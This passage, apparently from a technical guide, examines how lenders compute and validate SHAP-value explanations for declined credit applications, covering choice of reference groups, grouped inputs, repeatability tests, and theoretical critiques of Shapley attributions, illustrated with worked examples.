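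Replacing random references with similar ones changed the leading factor for 32% of declined applicants. The most common change was from delinquency to revolving credit, for 11% of applicants. Another 5% had the reverse change.

Sudjianto and Burakov also held the references fixed and replaced the trained model with the true formula. The leading factor changed for only 6.8% of applicants, so errors in the model had little effect on it. Training the model with a different software library had a similarly small effect. In this simulation, a lender worried about giving the wrong main reason had more to gain from choosing the reference carefully than from improving the model.

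Both the random and the similar references came from the same narrow band just past the cutoff. A lender could therefore follow the advice of Shanklin and colleagues and still have to choose between them, and that choice changes about a third of its leading reasons. Many of the individual changes offset each other, so the totals hardly differ. Delinquency was the leading reason for 57% of applicants with random references and 51% with similar ones.

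The exact percentages may differ for a real lender. The model had plenty of data from the same population and fitted it well, which helps explain the 93.2%. Sudjianto and Burakov also built the simulation so that the effect of one input depended strongly on others. They did not report the 32% comparison for real credit files.

#### One applicant with two leading reasons

One declined applicant in the simulation had an account more than 90 days late and was using 53% of a credit limit of $30,809. With random references, the SHAP value of revolving credit was −0.07, slightly in the applicant's favor. With similar references, it was +1.14, the largest value for any feature.

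| | Applicant | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average card utilization | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Average credit limit | $30,809 | $15,936 | $29,493 |
| Any account at least 30 days late | Yes | 54% of them | 100% of them |
| Average age of oldest account | 294 months | 81 months | 181 months |
| SHAP value of revolving credit | | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| SHAP value of delinquency | | 1.87 | 0.61 |
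| SHAP value of file age | | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| SHAP values of the other three groups, added up | | −0.44 | 0.01 |
| Gap | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random references used as much of their credit as the applicant did but had fewer late payments, so delinquency stood out. The similar references all had late payments, like the applicant, but used about half as much of their credit. The gap is almost the same in both columns.

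Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the shift between the two factors was the largest among comparable cases. Most applicants whose leading factor changed would show a smaller shift.

With random references, file age is the second-largest adverse factor, even though the applicant's oldest account is more than 24 years old. The simulation is designed to treat a young file as less risky when utilization is high, so the long history counted against the applicant. Real credit data may not show this pattern. A lender that printed "length of credit history" on this notice would be reporting its calculation correctly but would almost certainly confuse the reader.

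A reference group near the cutoff also requires a lot of data. When Sudjianto and Burakov applied their method to 9,443 real home-equity credit records, the passing band contained only 45 to 76 records, from which they drew 30 references for each applicant. A small lender might have to widen the band, which would bring in people further from the cutoff.

### Inputs that belong together

Card utilization is the balance divided by the limit, so software that switches these three inputs one at a time creates impossible records of the kind described earlier. For example, the applicant above could be compared with a single reference person who has the similar group's average balance ($8,089), limit ($29,493) and utilization (27%). Switching only the balance to the applicant's produces a record with $16,229 owed on a limit of $29,493 and utilization of 27%, when it should be 55%.

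Delinquency counts have the same problem. An account that is 90 days late is also 30 days late, but switching the two counts separately can produce a person with one account in the 90-day count and none in the 30-day count.

The remedy is to treat linked inputs as one group. The three card inputs then switch together, and the Shapley formula uses groups instead of single inputs. This also saves computation, because putting the simulation's 15 inputs into six groups cuts the number of combinations to score for each reference record from 32,768 to 64.

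Nair and colleagues also group inputs that are strongly correlated but not linked by an exact formula, partly to make the reasons easier to read. Another of their declined applicants had an 85.8% probability of default. With separate inputs, the number of accounts at least 30 days late accounted for 31.3% of the gap, the amount past due for 28.9%, credit age for 26.5%, and a second count of late accounts for 16.6%. (These add up to more than 100% because other inputs had small negative shares.) A notice with the top four reasons would have listed late payments three times. After grouping, late payments accounted for 75.7% and credit age for 30.2%, and the notice could list each once.

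The lender has to form the groups before it computes the SHAP values, because adding up ordinary TreeSHAP values for single inputs afterwards can give a different answer. Suppose a model adds 3 points only if an applicant has a high balance, a low limit and a past delinquency, and the reference person has none of these. Computed separately, each input gets 1 point, so the two card inputs, balance and limit, total 2. If the lender groups them first, the 3 points are split equally between the group and delinquency, so the card inputs total only 1.5.

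Grouping loses some detail. A large value for revolving credit doesn't show whether the problem is a high balance or a low limit, so the person who writes the notice has to work that out from the file. The applicant's balance was about twice the average for the similar references, while the limit was nearly the same, which suggests the problem is utilization.

The groups can also affect which reason comes first, since five inputs together can collect more points than one input. Grouping is easy to justify for inputs with an exact link, such as balance, limit and utilization. For correlated inputs, the lender has to decide how strong a correlation justifies grouping them, and it should do so before looking at any results. Even well-chosen groups can still produce odd combinations across groups, such as one person's long credit history with another's very recent first loan. These are probably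 less common when the references are similar to the applicant, because their values differ less.

### What to record about the choice

A lender that uses one reference for everyone can store it once per version, as described earlier. If the reference depends on the applicant, the lender has to record it for each decision. This takes little space. For 30,000 refusals with 50 references each, a list of four-byte record numbers comes to about 6 megabytes. The decision record should then include:

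- **The rule for choosing references**, with the width of the score band, the measure of similarity, the number of records and any random seed.
- **The model version and cutoff that decided who passed.** When Sudjianto and Burakov trained a second model on the same data with the CatBoost library, only 78% to 82% of the original references passed under it. Recalibrating the scores can also move people in or out of the band.
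- **The records used and their weights.** *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes how KernelSHAP can summarize the reference as a few weighted clusters. An auditor needs those weights as well.
- **A short description of the reference group**, such as its average score, utilization and share with late payments. Without this, a reader cannot tell what a value of −0.07 for revolving credit means.
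- **The grouping of inputs.**
- **Who chose the rule, when and why**, including any alternatives they tried.

"The training data" is too vague a description of the comparison group. *RelShap* (2026) treats the choice between the training data and the full dataset as unimportant, but only where the two have similar distributions. A lender usually knows the repayment history only of people it lent to, so its training data may contain few of the applicants it would decline. Such data is closer to approved applicants than to all applicants. In the simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, an earlier approval policy had accepted 69% of applicants, and those accepted had a default rate of 3.3%, compared with 8.7% for everyone who applied.

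Whoever picks the reference can favor convenient reasons, so the lender should fix the rule for choosing it before seeing the SHAP values and apply that rule to every refusal. SHAP values are quick to compute for a tree model, so the lender can also compute them against a second reasonable reference and mark the cases where the leading factor changes. A reviewer could then check whether the notice should name both factors. For the applicant with the late account, the notice would then list both delinquency and revolving credit, whichever reference the lender had chosen as its standard.

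## Testing whether the values are accurate and repeatable

Once a lender has chosen the model, the reference and the way to fill in unknown inputs, each decision has only one correct set of SHAP values. Software can still return different values because of a bug, a mismatched file or random sampling. An operator can check for these errors in several ways, starting by adding up the values.

### Adding up the values

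The additivity check described earlier compares the reference score plus the SHAP values with the score on file. It takes almost no computing time, so an operator can run it on every decision. It can reveal mismatched files or an input that the code has dropped.

SHAP values can add up to the wrong total and still rank the factors correctly. Lenders often recalibrate a model's raw scores to match observed default rates. Suppose the invented lender multiplies each raw score by 0.8 and adds 0.5, but computes SHAP values for the raw score. The applicant's values add up to 4, while the gap between the recalibrated scores is 3.2. Sudjianto and Burakov note that such recalibration multiplies every SHAP value by the same number, so the factors stay in the same order. To correct the total, the lender only has to multiply each value by 0.8 before storing it.

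SHAP values add up to the correct total whatever reference the lender chose, and KernelSHAP forces them to add up however few groups of inputs it has sampled. A correct total therefore can't show that the reference was suitable or that the values are accurate.

The check also misses values attached to the wrong inputs. Compared with a clean record, the applicant should get 2.5 for high card utilization and 1.5 for a past delinquency. If a bug swaps the two column names, the total is still 4, but the refusal letter gives the wrong main reason. A known-answer test would catch this. The operator runs the software on a small model whose SHAP values have been worked out by hand, then compares the results input by input. Including an input that the model ignores helps, because its interventional SHAP value should be zero.

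### Repeating the calculation

If the reference data stay the same, running interventional TreeSHAP again should give the same values apart from rounding. KernelSHAP's values vary randomly between runs, sometimes enough to change the reasons given for a decision.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* tested whether SHAP values are repeatable on two credit datasets, one income dataset and one diabetes dataset. The researchers kept each trained model fixed and computed the values five times per case, drawing 100 new reference records each time. In the German Credit dataset, the model refused one applicant with high confidence. One run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest for that applicant, while another ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest.

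Most cases were less extreme. With the same type of neural network, the same input ranked first in about 96% of runs on German Credit. On a larger dataset, Give Me Some Credit, the same input ranked first in 70.2% of runs, and the top input differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs.

Give Me Some Credit has 10 inputs, which form 1,024 groups, and the researchers let KernelSHAP score up to that many, so most of the disagreement probably came from the changing reference records. A lender that stored one set of 100 reference records would not see this disagreement, but its reasons would still depend on which records it drew. Fixing the random seed likewise makes a run repeatable without making it more accurate. The researchers also found that KernelSHAP's seed did not affect how the software sampled groups, so an operator should test whether a recorded seed reproduces the result.

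Using weighted clusters as the reference makes repeated runs agree more closely, but in these tests it often moved the values further from those computed with the full training data. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three inputs differed from the full-data result by more than the researchers' threshold in 89% of comparisons with weighted clusters and 6% with random reference records. To test accuracy as well as repeatability, an auditor can recompute the values for a sample of cases using the full training data and compare them with the stored ones.

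The comparison should cover the list of reasons as well as the size of the values. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, almost no pairs of runs exceeded the threshold for numerical distance, but between 10% and 65% exceeded the threshold for changes in the top three inputs, depending on the model and sampling method (excluding clusters). Small numerical changes can reorder inputs whose SHAP values are close. The auditor should also include clear-cut decisions, because for several models on this dataset, explanations of confident predictions varied more than those of borderline ones.

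#### When two factors are nearly tied

Suppose, as an invented example, that the true SHAP values of two inputs are 0.31 and 0.29. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The difference between the estimates is 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of

√(0.03² + 0.03²) = 0.042

A run puts the inputs in the wrong order if this difference falls below zero. Zero is 0.02/0.042 = 0.47 standard deviations below the average difference, so this happens in 32% of runs. Two runs disagree if exactly one of them has the wrong order, which happens about 43% of the time.

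| True values | Wrong order in one run | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 and 0.29 | 32% | 43% |
| 0.31 and 0.26 | 12% | 21% |
| 0.31 and 0.21 | 1% | 2% |

The standard deviation typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. To reduce the 32% to 5%, the operator would need a standard deviation of about 0.0086, which requires about 12 times as many samples.

Errors in SHAP values are rarely independent. KernelSHAP values must add up to a fixed total, so an error in one value is offset by errors in others. The operator can avoid assuming independence by repeating the calculation, say 20 times, and measuring how much the difference between two values varies.

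Near-ties matter most at the end of the list of reasons. If a lender gives four reasons and the fourth and fifth factors are nearly tied, which one the applicant hears about depends on chance. The lender can run more samples and, if the factors are still too close to separate, include both.

### Retraining the model

A lender can check whether its reasons would stay the same after a model update by retraining the model on similar data and explaining the same past decisions with the same reference.

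Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on 2005 data about 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan, using the same settings but different random seeds. For each model, they ranked the 79 inputs by the sum of each input's absolute SHAP values over all the data points.

The models predicted default about equally well, and their rankings of the inputs were similar. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement among rankings to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.9775. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. Ranks in the middle varied much more. The input showing whether the customer used revolving credit in August had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

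The high W partly reflects inputs that hardly matter. The input that came last in all 100 models indicates an eight-month payment delay in April, which only two of the 30,000 accounts had. Its total will be tiny in almost any model, so its steady rank raises W but doesn't show that the main reasons are stable. The amount paid in September was among the top four inputs in 78 models, so a lender that took its four reasons from this ranking would have left it out in the other 22.

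These rankings describe whole models, and the reasons for individual refusals could be more or less stable than the rankings. A new random seed is also a smaller change than new data. A lender preparing an update could train, say, 20 models on random resamples of its data and count how many produce the same reasons for each past refusal. Some of the new models will approve some of these applicants, and the lender should count those cases separately because there is no refusal to explain.

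Dataset size also affects whether retraining or new reference records change the explanations more. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, retraining generally had the larger effect on German Credit and the diabetes data, each with fewer than 1,000 records, while new reference records had the larger effect on the two larger datasets. A lender with little data may therefore gain more from making its model more stable than from running more SHAP samples.

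An explanation can be correct even if retraining the model changes it. When the invented lender retrained its model, delinquency overtook utilization as the largest factor, and each set of values was correct for its own model. Lin and Wang recommend extra scrutiny before a lender puts a high-ranking but unstable input in a notice. That is sensible, but a US lender can't leave out a principal reason just because a different model might have ranked it lower. It is better to treat the instability as a warning that the model may be relying almost arbitrarily on one correlated input over another.

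### Changing the named factors

Another check is to change the factors that an explanation names and see how far the score moves. Blattner and Spiess worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, to test explanation tools from seven companies and several open-source tools this way (*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, 2023). FinRegLab published an earlier version of the research in April 2022.

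The companies all explained the same set of credit models, which ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The data came from a US credit bureau and covered 2009 to 2017. For refused applicants, Blattner and Spiess asked two questions about the factors each tool identified:

- Were other applicants with similar characteristics also likely to be refused?
- Did a favorable change in these factors lower the predicted probability of default more than the same kind of change in random factors, or in factors closely correlated with them?

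Some tools did well on both, while others did no better than a random choice of factors. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for the complex models. The better tools also largely agreed with each other, especially when Blattner and Spiess grouped related inputs, such as 30-, 60- and 90-day mortgage delinquencies.

Blattner and Spiess could compare the tools with each other and with random choices, but they had no list of true reasons to check the tools' answers against. The credit bureau also made them hide the names of some inputs, so they couldn't test whether the tools led to good wording in a notice. The companies have since had more than three years to change their products, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. More recent studies by Lin and Wang and by Sudjianto and Burakov tested SHAP methods on credit data, not these companies' tools.

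The comparison with random factors is still useful because a lender can run it on its own model without knowing the true reasons. However, factors can beat a random choice without being the most important ones. Like interventional SHAP, the test may also create combinations of inputs that no real applicant has.

### What "faithful" can mean

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaves for a particular case. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this definition is incomplete because the same list of factors can be interpreted in different ways. It may mean that the score depends on these factors, or that these factors alone are enough to produce it. Values attached to the factors may also predict how much the score would change if the factors changed.

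Three measures help test whether an explanation is faithful. Infidelity is the average squared error when someone uses the SHAP values to predict changes in the model's score, and it should be low. Sufficiency is the drop in the score when only the top-ranked inputs keep their values and the rest switch to a baseline, and this drop should be small. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the top-ranked inputs switch to the baseline and the rest keep their values, and this drop should be large.

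Shanklin and colleagues constructed an example in which these measures disagree. The model has four yes-or-no inputs and gives the case a score of 20. Switching the inputs off one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points. The table compares three possible explanations, with sufficiency and comprehensiveness calculated from each one's two highest-ranked inputs.

| Explanation | Values for the four inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
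|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A has zero infidelity because it predicts the effect of each single switch exactly. But its top two inputs keep only 1 of the 20 points when the other two are off, while B's top two keep 7. A is more faithful than B by infidelity but less faithful by sufficiency, and C is the most faithful of the three by comprehensiveness. All the calculations are correct. The rankings differ because the inputs work in combination, so the effect of switching off one input is a poor guide to what two inputs do together.

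For the same reason, exact SHAP values can rank one factor below another even when correcting it would lower the predicted risk more. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high utilization add 4 points to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. A delinquency adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Compared with an applicant who has none of these problems, SHAP gives 2 points each to credit history and utilization, 3 to delinquency and 2.5 to inquiries. A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries, even though correcting the utilization figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure was a mistake in the credit file, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

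This notice would fail a test that changes one factor at a time, but such a test can miss factors that matter. If the model adds a penalty when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are bad for the applicant, correcting one doesn't remove the penalty, so neither factor appears to matter.

Shanklin and colleagues think the choice of measure should depend on the purpose of the explanation. For refusal notices, they find arguments both for sharing out joint effects, as SHAP does, and for pointing applicants to the corrections that would help most. They don't settle the question, but a lender still has to choose a measure, and should do so before it sees the results. A buyer should ask any supplier that advertises "faithful" explanations which measure it used and whether it tried others.

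### What US examiners found

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes examiners' reviews of auto lenders, some of whose models used more than a thousand inputs. The lenders had not validated that their methods for selecting the reasons in refusal notices were accurate. Examiners told them to test and validate these methods. The lenders then updated their policies and sent in validation reports, which the examiners were still reviewing at publication.

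The findings don't name any lender and may concern only one. They also don't specify which explanation methods were used or which tests would be enough, so they can't serve as a template for validating SHAP values. The CFPB's position on validation relied partly on the 2022 circular, which it has since withdrawn. But lenders must still give accurate reasons, and a lender that has never tested its method has little evidence that its reasons are accurate.

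### Reporting a pass rate beside coverage

A coverage rate is more informative if the operator also reports the share of explained decisions whose named reasons pass the checks. In the invented month, the lender stored SHAP values for 83.3% of declined applicants, and an auditor could reproduce 380 of a random sample of 400. Suppose the auditor now runs two more checks on those 380.

| Check | Explanations that fail | Explanations left |
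|---|---|---|
| The values add up and match a recomputation | 20 | 380 |
| At least 19 of 20 runs with new random draws give the same reasons | 28 | 352 |
| Changing the named factors lowers the score more than changing random ones | 12 | 340 |

The pass rate is 340 out of 400, or 85%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 81% to 88%. The lender could report this beside its coverage of 83.3%. Multiplying the two gives about 71%, the share of all declined applicants who have a stored explanation that passes.

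Retraining results belong on a separate line because they show how stable the model is, not whether a past explanation was correct.

The lender should publish the pass marks along with the rate, because it could raise the rate by accepting 15 matching runs out of 20, or by naming one factor per refusal instead of four. If it used the same random seed for all 20 runs, every explanation might pass the second check. It should also state the reference, since an explanation can pass all three checks even if the reference is unsuitable.

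## Whether a SHAP value shows influence on the decision

Accurate, repeatable SHAP values can still mislead a refused applicant about why the lender refused. They divide up the score, but the refusal depends on which side of the cutoff the score falls. An input with a large SHAP value can make no difference to the outcome, and one with a SHAP value of zero can decide it.

### Three questions about one refusal

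"Did this input influence the decision?" can mean any of the following:

- What share of the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score does the input receive? This is the SHAP value.
- Would changing this input alone reverse the decision?
- Does the input belong to a smallest set of inputs that secures the decision? A set secures the decision if the outcome stays the same whatever values the other inputs take. It is a smallest set if it no longer secures the decision once any one input is left out.

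The answers can differ even for a very simple model. Suppose the invented lender adds a third input, I, which is 1 if the applicant has several recent credit inquiries and 0 otherwise. The score is now

−2 + 2U + D + UD + 0.4I

and the lender still declines applicants who score above 0.5. The applicant has all three problems and scores 2.4. The reference record has none and scores −2.

| Input | SHAP value | Score if only this input is corrected | Does that reverse the refusal? | In a smallest set that secures the refusal? |
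|---|---|---|---|---|
| High utilization (U) | 2.5 | −0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Past delinquency (D) | 1.5 | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Recent inquiries (I) | 0.4 | 2.0 | No | No |

Inquiries have a positive SHAP value, but this lender's decisions never depend on them. Applicants with a delinquency and high utilization score 2 without inquiries and 2.4 with them, and both scores are above the cutoff. Everyone else scores 0.4 or less, even with inquiries. An applicant who read "recent inquiries" in her refusal letter might wait a year for them to drop off her file, and the lender would refuse her again.

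Utilization has a much larger SHAP value than delinquency, yet they have the same role in the decision. The refusal requires both, so correcting either would get her the loan.

### Attributing the decision instead of the score

The Shapley formula works for any numerical output, so the lender can apply it to the decision, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. Starting from the clean reference record, the output changes from 0 to 1 once both utilization and delinquency have switched, so whichever switches second is credited with the whole change. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5, and inquiries get 0. Unlike the SHAP values for the score, 2.5 and 1.5, these values show that utilization and delinquency play equal roles in the decision.

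SHAP can also explain the decision of the whole system, including its policy rules. If bankruptcy is one of the inputs, it then gets a SHAP value when an applicant is refused under the bankruptcy rule, whereas SHAP values for the score leave it out.

Attributing the decision removes all information about distance from the cutoff, so an applicant who missed it narrowly and one who missed it by a wide margin can get identical values. The lender also can't use TreeSHAP's shortcut of explaining each tree separately, because a yes-or-no decision is not a sum of the trees' decisions. It has to score hybrid records instead.

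The choice of reference also matters. With the 100 invented past applicants as the reference, the interventional SHAP values for the score are 1.55 for utilization and 1.15 for delinquency. For the decision, they are 0.35 for utilization and 0.45 for delinquency, so the order changes. The decision values add up to 0.8 because the lender refused 20 of the 100. Delinquency has the larger value for the decision because a refusal requires both high utilization and a delinquency, and 70 of the past applicants have no delinquency while only 60 have low utilization.

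### Joint effects and the cutoff

The earlier example from Shanklin and colleagues shows how much the cutoff can matter. Their applicant has a short credit history and high utilization, which add 4 points to the log-odds only when they occur together. The applicant also has a delinquency (3 points) and recent inquiries (2.5 points). Suppose the problem-free reference scores −6, so the applicant scores 3.5. Shanklin and colleagues don't specify a cutoff, so the table shows how the decision would be attributed under two invented ones.

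| Problem | SHAP value for the score | Score if only this problem is corrected | Value for the decision, cutoff 0 | Value for the decision, cutoff −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| High utilization | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Delinquency | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

A notice that gave the two reasons with the highest SHAP values would list delinquency and inquiries. With a cutoff of 0, this is a poor choice, because correcting either one alone would not get the applicant the loan, while correcting the credit history or the utilization figure alone would. A refusal requires history, utilization and at least one of the other two. Delinquency completes that combination only if it is switched third and inquiries last, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders. Its SHAP value for the decision is therefore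 2/24, or about 0.08.

With a cutoff of −1, the same notice names the right problems. Delinquency and inquiries together give a score of −0.5, which is enough for a refusal even if the applicant has no other problems. No single correction would help. The SHAP values for the score are the same under both cutoffs, so they cannot show whether the notice names the right problems.

Checking whether a single correction reverses the decision can also miss factors that matter, because either of two factors may trigger the same penalty. Suppose a lender adds 4 points to a base score of −2 if a defaulted debt appears in the original creditor's records *or* in a collection agency's. The applicant's debt appears in both, so she scores 2. Correcting either record alone leaves the score at 2, so neither appears to matter. SHAP gives 2 points to each, which is more helpful because it points her to both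 records.

Shanklin and colleagues accept that sharing out joint effects has the advantage of not counting the same effect in full for several factors. But they argue that this justifies ranking the reasons by SHAP value only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the score difference. Regulation B's comments don't require that reading. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice doesn't have to contain shares. A lender that ranks reasons this way therefore needs a better argument than the mathematical properties of Shapley values.

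### When an irrelevant input gets the largest value

Applying SHAP to the decision instead of the score removes the mismatch between the two, but it doesn't always show which inputs matter to the decision. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the output, and irrelevant otherwise. They found models with yes-or-no outputs for which an irrelevant input has the largest SHAP value.

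One of their models has four inputs, each 0 or 1. We call the first input the switch and the other three the signs. The output is 1 if the switch is 0 and exactly one sign is 1, and 0 otherwise.

The case to explain has all four inputs at 0, so the output is 0. If the three signs stay at 0, the output stays 0 whatever the switch's value. Changing any one sign to 1 would change the output. The three signs are therefore the only minimal set of inputs that guarantees this output, and the switch is irrelevant.

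The reference is all 16 possible combinations of inputs, weighted equally. Three of the combinations give 1, so the average output is 3/16. The table shows how the SHAP value of the switch is calculated.

| Signs already known | Number of such groups | Average output before the switch is known | Average output after | Weight per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| One | 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
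| Two | 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The weighted changes add up to 11/64, so the irrelevant switch gets a value of about 0.172. Each of the three signs gets about −0.120. The four values correctly add up to −3/16, the output of 0 minus the average output, but the switch has the largest value in absolute terms.

The switch gets this value because a setting of 1 would force the output to 0. A setting of 0 therefore makes an output of 1 more likely on average, as long as at least one sign is unknown. In the actual case, all the signs are 0, so the setting of the switch does not affect the output.

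The opposite error can also occur. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, A and B, and these scores:

| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| A = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case has A = B = 1 and scores 1. A = 1 guarantees that score whatever B is. But with all four combinations of A and B as the reference, A gets a SHAP value of 0 and B gets 0.25. If B is unknown, learning that A is 1 raises the average score from 0.75 to 1. If B is already known to be 1, learning that A is 1 lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, which cancels out the increase.

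Computed against each reference record separately, A's value is 0.5 when the case is compared with A = B = 0 and −0.5 when it is compared with A = 0, B = 1. An operator who kept these separate values could see that the zero was an average of two opposite effects. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) uses the same kind of cancellation in a general proof, pairing up groups of inputs so that the effects of a relevant input cancel exactly.

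#### How common the problem is

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant models with four yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. They explained all 16 possible cases for each model.

| Finding | Models with at least one such case | Instances found, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input has a non-zero value | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant input has a larger absolute value than a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
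| A relevant input has a value of zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant input has the largest absolute value | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The share of models looks much worse than the share of cases because a model counts if even one of its 16 cases is bad. Most of these models are also unlike anything a lender would use. In the switch example, one warning sign turns the output on and a second turns it off again.

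*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that, for any number of inputs from four upwards, there are models in which an irrelevant input has the largest Shapley value. The problem therefore isn't limited to toy models, but the proof doesn't show how often it occurs in credit or fraud models.

#### Objections to this notion of relevance

Huang and Marques-Silva defend their definition with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest adequate explanation. If a set of inputs guarantees the output and one of them is irrelevant, the others guarantee it on their own, so there is no reason to mention the irrelevant one. This argument is persuasive if the question is what guaranteed the outcome, but there are several reasons to doubt that it shows SHAP values are wrong in general.

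SHAP values depend on what a decision is compared with, which in the switch example is all 16 combinations. Most of these also have an output of 0, so they are a strange reference for explaining why the output is 0 and not 1. If the reference contains only the three combinations with an output of 1, the switch is 0 in all of them and gets a SHAP value of zero, while each sign gets −1/3. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) lists as a possible criticism of this research that other definitions of Shapley values exist, though the definition it uses is well established.

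But choosing a reference with the opposite outcome doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, and anyone with both a high balance and a late payment. The applicant has a bankruptcy and a high balance, and the approved reference person has only a late payment. The bankruptcy alone is enough for refusal, so the balance is irrelevant. Yet SHAP applied to the decision still gives the balance a value of 1/3, because the lender would refuse a hybrid with the applicant's high balance and the reference person's late payment.

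Relevance also depends on what counts as the same output. Létoffé and colleagues allow a tolerance when the output is a score. In the three-input lender's model, inquiries are relevant if the score must stay at exactly 2.4, because removing them lowers it to 2. With a tolerance of 0.5, they are irrelevant. Someone has to choose the tolerance, as with the reference for SHAP.

A set of inputs secures a decision only if the outcome holds for every combination of the other inputs, including impossible ones, such as an account that is 90 days late but not 30 days late. A factor can therefore count as relevant because of a record that no applicant could have. Relevance is also a yes-or-no property, so it doesn't help a lender choose four reasons from ten relevant factors.

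The critics derive their definition from abduction, which is logical reasoning from an observation to what would explain it. Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge that this connection is controversial and defend it in an appendix. The practical argument doesn't depend on that connection, because anyone can check that changing the switch alone leaves the output at 0.

#### Proposed repairs

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proposed the critics' first alternative, a measure based on a list of all the smallest sets. It is designed to give zero to all irrelevant inputs and no others. They accept that it is hard to compute for complex models, which can have a huge number of such sets.

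Their later proposals keep the Shapley formula but change v(S), which is normally an average output. Létoffé and colleagues instead base it on whether S is enough to guarantee the output. In the simplest form, v(S) is 1 if S is enough and 0 otherwise. Political scientists measure voting power in a similar way, by how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

| Example | Usual SHAP values | Values based on securing the output |
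|---|---|---|
| Invented lender: utilization, delinquency, inquiries | 2.5, 1.5, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Switch and three signs | 0.172, −0.120, −0.120, −0.120 | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Inputs A and B | 0, 0.25 | 1, 0 |

For the invented lender, the repaired values match those from attributing the decision against a clean record. This happens whenever each problem can only make a refusal more likely and the reference has no problems. The clean values are then the most favorable possible, so a hybrid record that fails with them would fail with any others.

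The repair is hard to carry out because the software has to rule out every exception to find out whether a set secures the output, and averaging a sample of records can't do that. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that any version of Shapley values that respects relevance is unlikely to have a fast exact algorithm, even for some models whose usual SHAP values are quick to compute. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) studies this difficulty further and outlines a simple change to the SHAP software that corrects some of the problems. The repaired values also don't reflect the size of the score gap, so they would suit explaining a refusal better than checking how the scoring model works.

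### What SHAP values cannot settle on their own

The examples so far involve particular models, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024). Their theorem covers every explanation method that has two of the properties described earlier, additivity (which the paper calls completeness) and linearity, so it covers SHAP. It also assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, someone who uses the values to infer how the model behaves can do no better than random guessing. The result applies to several common tasks, including describing how the model responds to changes near a particular case, finding inputs that the model should not rely on, and advising people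 on how to get a better result.

Two invented lenders illustrate how this can happen. The original lender uses the three-input formula above. A rival has the same cutoff of 0.5 and uses

−2 + 3U + 2D − UD + 0.4I

| | Original lender | Rival lender |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's score | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Reference score | −2 | −2 |
| SHAP values for U, D and I | 2.5, 1.5, 0.4 | 2.5, 1.5, 0.4 |
| Score after correcting utilization | −0.6 (approved) | 0.4 (approved) |
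| Score after correcting the delinquency | 0.4 (approved) | 1.4 (refused) |

Correcting the delinquency would get her the loan at the original lender but not at the rival, where high utilization is enough for a refusal. An adviser who saw only the scores, the cutoff and the SHAP values could not tell which lender she had applied to.

In this example, SHAP interaction values would distinguish the two lenders, because the joint effect of utilization and delinquency is +1 at the original lender and −1 at the rival. In larger models, joint effects of three or more inputs can leave the same kind of doubt.

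The theorem shows that inference from SHAP values can fail this badly, not that it always does. Useful inferences are still possible when the class of possible models is narrow enough. If an adviser knows that a scorecard adds up separate points for yes-or-no inputs, a SHAP value of 1.5 for a delinquency, measured against a clean record, means that correcting the delinquency will lower the score by exactly 1.5. The adviser can then use the score and the cutoff to work out whether the decision would change.

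### When an explanation is informative

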